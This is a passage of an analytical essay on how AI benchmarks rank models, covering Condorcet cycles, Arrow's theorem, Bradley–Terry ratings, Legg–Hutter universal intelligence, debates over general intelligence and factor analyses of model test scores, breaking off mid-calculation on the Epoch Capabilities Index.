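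### Three systems that beat one another in a circle

A tester can avoid choosing a scale by ignoring the scores and using only the order of the systems on each task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls such benchmarks ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal. It compares an ordinal benchmark to an election, with tasks as the voters and AI models as the candidates. An obvious rule is to count one system as better than another if it does better on most tasks.

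Suppose P, Q and R finish in these orders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | P | Q | R |
| Task 2 | Q | R | P |
| Task 3 | R | P | Q |

Suppose system P beats system Q on tasks 1 and 3, Q beats system R on tasks 1 and 2, and R beats P on tasks 2 and 3. Whichever system a tester ranks first, another beats it on two of the three tasks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in elections in 1785, and people now call it a Condorcet cycle.

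In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found a real cycle among older language models. The "voters" were three measures of performance on the same formal logic questions: accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. When they searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures, they found cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

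The three comparisons in a cycle are all true, whatever a ranker's opinion, but no ranking agrees with all of them. Unlike "is taller than", "does better on most tasks" doesn't always put things in a single order. A tester who ranks P first anyway is making a choice that the results don't determine. A cycle that isn't due to chance is also evidence against realists who think the tasks all measure a single capacity. If the tasks measured it accurately, the systems would finish in the same order on every task, and there could be no cycle.

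### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting isn't the only rule with such problems. Applied to benchmarks, his theorem concerns any rule that takes the order of three or more systems on each of several tasks and turns these orders into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of orders on the tasks.
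- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if it puts P above Q and Q above R, it also puts P above R.
- If one system does better than another on every task, the rule ranks it higher.
- How the rule ranks two systems depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on how any other system does.
- No single task settles every comparison by itself.

Majority voting fails the second condition whenever there is a cycle. Many ordinal benchmarks instead use a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a system wins across all tasks and opponents. This always produces a consistent ranking, but it fails the fourth condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a new model N joins X, Y and Z:

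| Number of tasks | Order before N joins | Order after N joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

X does better than Y on six of the nine tasks, whether or not N is included. Without N, X and Y tie with ten wins each. N loses to Y on all nine tasks but to X on only six, so adding N puts Y ahead by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for X, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

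Adding a model to a real leaderboard can also reverse the order of two others. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school history by their average position for accuracy, speed and length, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 moved up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus dropped to fifth, although neither model had changed.

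### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every ranking is arbitrary. Any rule that meets the third condition will still put C below A and B, which dominate it. The theorem also depends on the first condition, which requires a rule to handle even patterns of results that never occur.

Cycles are impossible, for example, if the results are single-peaked, meaning that the systems can be arranged along a line so that, on every task, performance falls steadily on either side of the best system. With three systems, the middle one can then never come last. The results for P, Q and R are not single-peaked, because each system comes last on one of the tasks. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, gives the same result for Condorcet's original example.

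Gordienko and colleagues checked 198,702 combinations of models, measures and subjects. Majority voting produced a consistent ranking in about 94 per cent of them, compared with 67 per cent for random orders. The figure was 100 per cent with three measures of accuracy, but 81 per cent with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Consistent rankings were therefore more common when the measures were similar, which is also when combining them adds the least information.

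Another way round the theorem is to use the scores. P, Q and R might have got these:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 58 | 70 | 72.7 |
| Q | 60 | 62 | 66 | 62.7 |
| R | 55 | 60 | 71 | 62.0 |

The orders on the three tasks are the same as before, but it now looks reasonable to put P first, because R beats P by only a point or two on two tasks and loses by 35 on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a similar argument by the economist Amartya Sen, that using only people's orders of preference is easier to justify in a vote than when a planner is judging which policy is best for society. The planner may need to know how much each person gains or loses. A benchmark is more like the planner's problem, since tasks don't have to count equally the way voters do.

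To use this information, though, the tester has to assume that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt point out that a task with an unusually wide range of scores can dominate the average, and that points may be much easier to gain on some tasks than on others. A common remedy is to measure each score in standard deviations from the tested systems' average on that task. But the units then depend on which systems took part, so adding a system can again change the order of the others.

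### Diverse benchmarks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily real rankings change. Their diversity score is 0 if the models finish in the same order on every task and 1 if the orders are as varied as random ones. They then looked for the largest reordering they could cause with changes that shouldn't matter. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and then added weaker ones. For seven that average scores, they replaced correct answers in the answer key with random ones, which makes a task noisier but shouldn't change which models do better at it.

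More diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for the others. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, diversity was 0.82 and the worst changes reversed 54 per cent of the pairs among the top 100 models. On GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, diversity was 0.16 and the worst changes reversed 11 per cent of pairs.

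Zhang and Hardt made their tests severe by allowing about 99 per cent of a task's answers to be randomised. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task to about a hundredth of their size, which has the same effect as cutting the task's weight to a hundredth. So for benchmarks that average scores, the tests mostly measured how much the weights matter. When Zhang and Hardt left at least half of each task's answers unchanged, only 13 per cent of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, though one model still moved about 45 places.

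Some of the win-rate results also sound worse than they are. In more than half of the benchmarks, a model moved at least half the maximum possible distance. In seven of the eleven, though, half the maximum is only two places, because those benchmarks had 26 models and the top fifth of 26 is about five.

The trade-off between diversity and stability is partly a matter of logic. If the systems finish in the same order on every task, changing the weights or adding another system can't rearrange them. Zhang and Hardt also found that none of the 18 benchmarks was both diverse and stable. A ranking is therefore stable mainly when the tasks produce largely the same order, as they do to some extent in human intelligence tests.

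A ranking rule should be hard to rig as well as stable, because developers try to cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to take first place, assuming that the model then comes top on each of them. On a leaderboard with 24 reasoning tasks, the typical model would need 22 if the ranking used win rates, 13 if it used averages and 12 if it used medians or majority voting. The win rate is therefore the hardest of these rules to rig, even though adding an irrelevant model can change the order in which it ranks the others.

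### Ratings from head-to-head contests

Sometimes there are no task scores to combine. Chess players win or lose games, and people or AI judges choose the better of two chatbots' answers. The usual method is then the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a rating, r, such that

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If P beats Q twice as often as it loses, and Q does the same against R, the model predicts that P will beat R four times as often as it loses, or 80 per cent of the time. Chess's Elo ratings use the same formula with different units. A lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91 per cent.

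Twenty competitors make 190 pairs, but the model describes the chances of winning in every pair with 19 numbers, because only the differences between the twenty ratings matter. If those 19 numbers predict the results of all 190 pairs well, that is a fact about the competitors, and the person who calculated the ratings couldn't have made it true through their choice of numbers.

The model can also fail when wins form a cycle. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the example of rock–paper–scissors. Rock loses to paper, paper loses to scissors, and scissors lose to rock, so each would need a higher rating than itself. Fitted to P, Q and R in the Condorcet cycle, the model gives all three the same rating and predicts that each will beat each of the others half the time, but P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P on two tasks out of three.

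Cycles also cause trouble for testers who save money by comparing every system with a single baseline. If P beats the baseline Q, and Q beats R, then P ranks above R even though R beats P. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles when an AI judge compared chatbots. It also compared all 20 models with one another and calculated Bradley–Terry ratings from the results. This raised the correlation with an outside ranking only from 0.950 to 0.964, so in that case the cycles had not made the single-baseline ranking much less accurate.

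Other models can represent cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) estimates the chances of winning without assuming that the competitors can be put in a single order, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates the part of the results that fits such an order from the part that is cyclic. When cycles are strong, these models can predict a match between two systems better than ratings do, but the cyclic part can't be turned into a simple ranking.

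### Publishing less than a full ranking

A tester doesn't have to rank every pair. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (Rodemann and Blocher, 2024) compares methods for training AI models and doesn't rank two methods against each other when each is better by a different measure. For A, B and C, this means reporting that A and B are both better than C, without ranking A against B.

The drawback of a partial order is that it may rank very few pairs of systems. If two systems are equally good and their results on different tasks are unrelated, the chance that one dominates the other is 25 per cent with three tasks but only about 0.2 per cent with ten. A single unlucky result can also prevent a better system from dominating a worse one. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) found that a strict standard of dominance ranked only two pairs of machine-learning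 methods. A looser standard, which also uses information about the size of the differences, gave a much fuller ordering of the same methods.

Majority voting can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Beyond Arrow* recommends reporting a shortlist in such cases, made up of the smallest group of methods that all beat every method outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning data, majority voting gave a complete ranking for 40. On another 21, one method beat all the others. The shortlist excluded at least one method on 18 of the remaining 19, so voting narrowed the choice on all but one of the 80 datasets.

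Testers can also publish the share of weightings under which each comparison holds. For three tasks, every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one task. At the first corner A leads B by 30 points, while at the other two B leads by 20 and 15. The line on which they tie cuts the sides that meet at the first corner 30/50 and 30/45 of the way along. A's share of the triangle is therefore

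(30 / 50) × (30 / 45) = 0.4

So B leads A under 60 per cent of all weightings and trails it under the other 40 per cent, while C comes last under all of them. This is much more informative than the three scores alone (B 61.7, A 60.0, C 43.3).

An anti-realist can rightly object that the 60 per cent also depends on a human choice, because it treats every weighting as equally reasonable. If each task must count for at least a fifth, B's share rises to about 66 per cent. The figure isn't the probability that B is really better, and the tester should say which weightings she included. But C's share of first places is zero whichever weightings she includes.

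A leaderboard can also let readers choose the weights. Someone who mostly needs the first task would see that A suits her best, and someone who needs all three equally would choose B. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that report the best result so far under any weights a user requests. It examines how many hidden test problems these leaderboards need to stay accurate as developers keep submitting new models.

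## Does "smarter than humans" require a universal measure of intelligence?

People who predict that machines will become smarter than humans rarely say which tasks they mean or how much each should count. They wouldn't need to if someone could define intelligence over all possible tasks. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to write such a definition in the 2000s.

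### Every environment a computer could simulate

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise, they defined an agent as anything that chooses actions, such as a person or a program. They defined an environment as anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that the agent tries to maximise.

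Their longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), gives a guessing game as an example. Someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar each time it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" is right half the time, while guessing at random is right a third of the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices the bias can earn more by changing its guess. The measure therefore rewards learning as well as existing skill.

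Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and they scale the rewards so that no agent can earn more than 1 in total in any of them. Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter measure an environment's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates it, and halve the weight for each extra bit. An agent's intelligence is then

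Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(μ)

where K(μ) is the description length of environment μ, V(μ) is the reward the agent can expect to earn there, and the sum runs over all environments.

They favour simple environments because people also favour simplicity when they reason. An IQ test might ask what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

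On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward in which circumstances scores higher. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can always find the shortest description of an environment. Legg and Hutter therefore present their formula as a definition rather than a test, though they suggest that a tester could estimate the score from a sample of environments.

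### How a change of language reverses the order

The formula seems to leave people nothing to choose, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. (Strictly, Legg and Hutter choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but the effect is the same.)

Suppose agent A earns 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, agent B does the opposite, and neither earns anything anywhere else.

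| Reference language | Length of environment one | Length of environment two | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 3 bits | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

A ranks above B in the first language and below B in the second, although neither agent's behavior has changed. Choosing a language amounts to choosing weights for the tasks.

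We can easily invent a language that favours a particular agent. We could take any existing language, put a 1 in front of all its programs, and let the one-bit program "0" stand for chess. Chess would then count for half of the total score. If Deep Blue scored 0.1 in the old language and always wins at chess, it would now score about 0.55. A flexible learner that scored 0.6 in the old language but always loses at chess would drop to about 0.3.

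The invariance theorem gives Legg and Hutter a partial defence. Any universal language can run a translator for any other, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to any description. A 100-bit translator hardly matters for a file whose shortest description is a million bits long. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a difference of two bits was enough to reverse the ranking of A and B. A few extra bits also matter most for the environments with the shortest descriptions, which contribute most to the score.

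Legg and Hutter acknowledged in both papers that using a different language could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple, but they didn't prove this.

### A language in which doing nothing is brilliant

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter had helped to define, "entirely subjective". The paper describes an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to "hell", where it never receives any reward again, and any other first move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always the maximum. If the chosen weights give this environment 99 per cent of the total, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.99.

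Legg and Hutter had discussed a milder trap. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one at a time. Anyone who says "Yes" gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when they get shot. Legg and Hutter argued that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer in that round, and that a dim person who says "No" is just lucky. Their formula would normally rank the two the same way, because a rule with a strange exception takes longer to describe than a rule without one, so it counts for less. But if the rules are described in a language with a very short command for this game, the dim person could score higher.

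Leike and Hutter also prove that any fixed behaviour a computer could follow, including doing nothing, comes as close as we like to the highest possible score in some language. They do this by giving great weight to an environment that sends an agent to hell as soon as it departs from that behaviour. If AIXI uses these weights, it sticks to the behaviour as long as it expects to earn at least a little reward. It might keep predicting only a third of the digits in a sequence correctly, even though random guessing would get half right.

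The invariance theorem works for prediction but not for action because an agent's actions affect what it can learn. A program that predicts tomorrow's weather will find out what the weather was, whatever it predicted. But an agent that never opens a door because it assumes there is danger behind it may never find out that the assumption was wrong.

Leike and Hutter also conclude that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, which rules out the one kind of comparison that doesn't depend on weights. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, there is an environment that brings about that situation and rewards only the first agent's choice, and another that rewards only the second's.

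Allowing only natural languages would rule out contrived ones, such as a language with a one-bit command for punishing AIXI. No one has proved that all natural languages would rank a good learner above Deep Blue, though they might, and there is no agreed definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to define it by how easily different machines can simulate one another, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Leike and Hutter considered requiring a short translator to and from some standard language, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

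Switching languages can reverse which of two agents has the higher Legg–Hutter intelligence, whereas switching from kilometres to miles never changes which of two roads is shorter. Once people agree on a language, though, each agent's score is as objective as the score of a baseball game.

Even if everyone accepted a universal measure of intelligence, it might not measure what we want to know. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by universal AI, his name for AIXI. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with much more information about roads.

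### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Some critics told Legg and Hutter that universal intelligence was impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. Under the original theorem, all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight.

The same thing happens with prediction. Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. A program that always predicts a repeat of the second digit is right about four of the eight possible strings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always predicts a change is right about the other four. No other rule does better, because each pair of opening digits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another.

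The result depends on weighting the strings equally. If 000 and 111 each count three times as much as any other string, the first program is right two-thirds of the time and the second a third. Legg and Hutter replied to their critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. That is a good answer, but it doesn't show which unequal weights are right.

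The assumption of equal weights also describes our world poorly. It gives a world where the sun rises at random the same weight as one where it rises every morning. A system that learns from experience has an advantage in the second world, which is much more like ours.

### General or universal?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which computers play far better than people, who don't have enough memory to search many possible lines of play.

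Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, so with enough time, memory and data it could in theory learn anything computable. He also gave more weight to the fact that people invented chess than to how badly they play it.

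LeCun is right that people can't do everything well, but Hassabis didn't claim that they could. Hassabis's own argument is weaker than it sounds, because an old home computer with unlimited memory could run any learning program written for it, and that wouldn't make it as intelligent as a person. What people can learn in a lifetime is better evidence of how general their intelligence is than what they could learn with unlimited time.

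LeCun and three other researchers then set out his side at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. They think we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots.

That fraction is tiny mainly because most possible functions have no pattern. For example, a rule might use the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a patient's symptoms to decide whether the patient is ill. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ rules. Fewer than one in a thousand of these rules can be described in under 1,014 bits, because there are too few descriptions that short. Describing any of the others saves at most ten bits compared with listing all 1,024 verdicts.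 A doctor could be hopeless at nearly all of these rules and still be excellent at diagnosis, because real diseases follow simpler ones.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system would have this kind of intelligence if it could learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and could also learn useful things they can't do. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, not by how many it can already perform.

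They argue that definitions of AGI based on human abilities aren't really general, since evolution shaped those abilities for survival. In their view, OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing set of tests. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition on the grounds that no finite system could do well in all computable environments, and that it emphasises ability over adaptability.

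These objections to Legg and Hutter aren't very strong. A scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the end of it, as with temperature and absolute zero. Legg and Hutter's agents also have to adapt, because no one tells them in advance how an environment works.

Measuring how fast systems learn doesn't avoid the problem of weighting tasks either. If one system learns chess in a day and welding in a month, and another does the reverse, someone still has to decide which matters more, and also which tasks are important. But Goldfeder and colleagues' definition doesn't need a total score. A system that can learn to beat people at every important task meets the first part of the definition however we weight those tasks.

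They argue for specialisation because resources are limited. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tasks has less for each one, so they expect it to lose to a system that concentrates on a few. This argument assumes that each task needs its own share of energy, but some of what a system learns is useful for many tasks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn about the dangers of superintelligent AI, give an example of this in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two women move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never been, avoid rush-hour traffic and even help design the streets of another town.

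Yudkowsky and Soares answer yes to the question in their title. They say that generality comes in degrees and that human intelligence isn't universal, since people can't learn to play chess as well as the best computers. But people are much more general than Deep Blue, which couldn't play checkers. A variant of the program that mastered Go later broke records in chess and excelled at Atari games. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and suggest looking at how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows.

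That is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, so part of the disagreement is about whether to call an adaptable system "general". They also disagree on substance, about how much one kind of learning can help with another. The Go example supports Yudkowsky and Soares because the same method worked for very different games. But the program had to learn each game separately, and each trained version was a specialist. This also roughly matches what Goldfeder and colleagues hope for, an adaptable learner that produces specialists.

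### Model X and Model Y

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model, on which every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale. They imagine a formula, Model X, that combines a system's results on every kind of cognitive task into one number. The formula might include a penalty, so that brilliance at one thing can't make up for incompetence at something important. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

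Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think that including more environments would help. People's intelligence seems general to them because they usually stay in places that suit them, but their plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. People also can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard.

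Leike and Hutter's results support part of this argument, because they show that another set of weights always gives a very different answer. But those weights can be absurd, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel need a Model Y that is about as plausible as Model X. They assert that such a model always exists but don't prove it.

Whether reasonable measures agree on which of two systems is smarter depends on the systems. Suppose a machine scores 95 on nine tasks and 20 on a tenth, while a typical person scores 75 on the nine and 50 on the tenth. With equal weights, the machine averages 87.5 and the person 72.5. Under any weighted average, the machine stays ahead unless the tenth task counts for at least 40 per cent of the total. But a measure that judges each system by its weakest task puts the person ahead by 50 to 20. That measure would be reasonable if the tenth task were understanding instructions,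 which the other nine might depend on, but not if it were whistling.

If its tenth score rose from 20 to 60, the machine would dominate the person. Model X and Model Y would still give the machine different numbers, but both would rank it above the person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a precise figure such as 3.56 is arbitrary, but that doesn't make every comparison between a machine and a person arbitrary.

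### Does an intelligence explosion need a scale?

Some people predict an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve faster and faster. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that these predictions sometimes assume the linear model. An exponential curve might plot intelligence against time, but they argue that intelligence can't grow exponentially if it has no linear order.

This is correct, and the argument could go further, because even an order isn't enough to show that intelligence is growing exponentially. Suppose a company releases five AI systems a year apart, each more intelligent than the one before. We could number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Both put the systems in the right order, but only the second looks exponential. To choose between them, we would need at least an interval scale, like Celsius. Someone who draws an exponential curve of intelligence therefore needs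 to say what the units are.

The original argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a scale of intelligence. In 1965, I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, it could design a better machine than people can. Good compared the machine with people one activity at a time, and the process he described depends mainly on how well machines can design other machines.

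We can measure the speed of such a process in months. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor, and each new machine takes half as long as the last. The design times are then 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and they add up to less than 24 months no matter how many generations there are.

The times might not keep halving. A machine could be very good at writing programs but poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, and the process would then have to wait for people. Uneven abilities are a good reason to doubt that an explosion would be as fast as in the example. But that doubt is about which skills machine design requires, and it would be just as reasonable if intelligence had a single scale.

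### Better at most of what matters

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Like Good, he compares machines with people in many areas and doesn't need to add up the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will reach this point, and expect AI systems to keep an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses for as long as they are built differently from us. That is a prediction about what AI will be able to do, and Bostrom's definition makes sense even if nothing ever meets it.

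A forum post, *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, also objects to diagrams that put animals, people and AI on one line. Its writer asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write code and speak dozens of languages. No human has that combination of abilities, so the writer concluded that people and AI don't belong on a one-dimensional scale.

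One commenter agreed that a single scale described the AI systems of the time poorly. But he expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought a single line would show that well enough. His argument is sound if his forecast is right, because the choice of weights matters less as one system gets ahead on more tasks. Another commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 model had managed the 269-word task. That is a reason not to base a general conclusion on one weakness, though it doesn't show that all the others will disappear.

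Being better at most tasks, even if not all, can also have large consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale couldn't survive a dive through the air, but people in machines can fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales. This comparison exaggerates what any one person can do, since aircraft and submarines took many generations to develop. But it shows why a list of things that animals do better may be a poor guide to who has more power. For example, whales can hold their breath much longer than people can, but people were still able to hunt them from ships.

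"Most tasks" is still a vague standard, because we can change the count by dividing one task into several. It becomes clearer when someone specifies what they predict a machine will be able to do. If they predict that it could run a company without human help, the relevant tasks are those needed to run a company, which don't include echolocation. If they predict that machines will take over AI research, the relevant tasks are those needed for research. A machine could outperform people on one set of tasks but not the other, so whether it is "smarter than humans" depends on the prediction.

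Being better than people at most tasks isn't always enough to replace them. A machine that does 95 per cent of a surgeon's job better than any surgeon can't replace her if it can't stop a patient from bleeding. But a machine that is very good at the few tasks that matter can have serious effects long before it is better than people at most things. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who expect AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent might be caught off guard.

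## Do AI systems' test scores fall on a common scale?

AI researchers can download the test scores of hundreds of models, whereas psychologists have to recruit people and test them. When AI researchers analyse these scores as Spearman analysed schoolchildren's results, they find, much as he did, that those who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

### What factor analysis finds in AI models

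In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. A single factor didn't fit the scores well. They got an acceptable fit by adding a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing, much as Spearman had to accept group factors. With both factors included, the general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variation, somewhat more than the 40 to 60 per cent that is usual for people. The tests' average loading on the general factor is 0.81.

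According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), another early analysis, by Burnell and colleagues, found three factors instead of one, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and researchers can extract a general factor from correlated abilities, as psychologists did with Thurstone's. The three-factor result is therefore closer to the one-factor result than it first appears. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different collection.

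In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 publicly available models and concluded that a small number of underlying capabilities explain their performance. On their account, model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute (the amount of calculation used in training) into those capabilities.

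Later studies also find a dominant factor, but they differ on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten popular benchmarks and found one factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the main factor accounts for only about half of the variation. The language of the tests doesn't seem to matter much. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one main factor in eight sets of Danish tests, and similar results in Scandinavian and English collections.

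The 90 per cent is the least reliable of these figures. It comes from the weighted-sum method, which would give 20 per cent even if the five tests had nothing in common, and in a sample of 19 models, a few very weak ones can change the result a lot. The paper's correlations are also inconsistent. It counts 28 pairs among six benchmarks, when there can be only 15, and it gives the lowest correlation as 0.42 in one place but mentions one of 0.04 in another.

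Burnham's figure is probably a better guide to recent models because he used a wide range of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. But many scores were missing, and he filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models, which tends to reinforce any pattern already in the data.

Some pairs of tests don't fit a single factor, such as the mathematics and reasoning benchmarks that Sha and Zhao found to be negatively correlated. If one factor explained all the correlations and both benchmarks had positive loadings on it, their correlation would be positive.

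### Old models and new models

The correlations also depend on how far apart the models were released. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although the description of the method on Epoch's page swaps these two figures. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years tend to correlate more highly, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

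This can happen even if two skills have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the average score on a coding test rises over five years from 30 to 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the average on a map-reading test does the same. Among models released in the same year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and being good at coding tells us nothing about map-reading. The yearly averages have a variance of 200 and the scores within each year have a variance of 100. If each year has the same number of models, the two tests correlate across all five years at

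200 / (200 + 100) ≈ 0.67

That correlation is real and would help someone guess whether a 2026 model reads maps better than a 2022 model, but it would not help them choose between two models released last month.

A study of 591 AI models may contain far fewer than 591 independent examples, because companies release the same model in several sizes and versions. Most of the people in a psychologist's sample, by contrast, are unrelated.

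### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. There were 41 benchmarks in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula is

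predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent and a slope added. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores change on either side of that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of about 162.5, which is 17.1 above that difficulty. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 17.1 is about 3.59, and the formula gives

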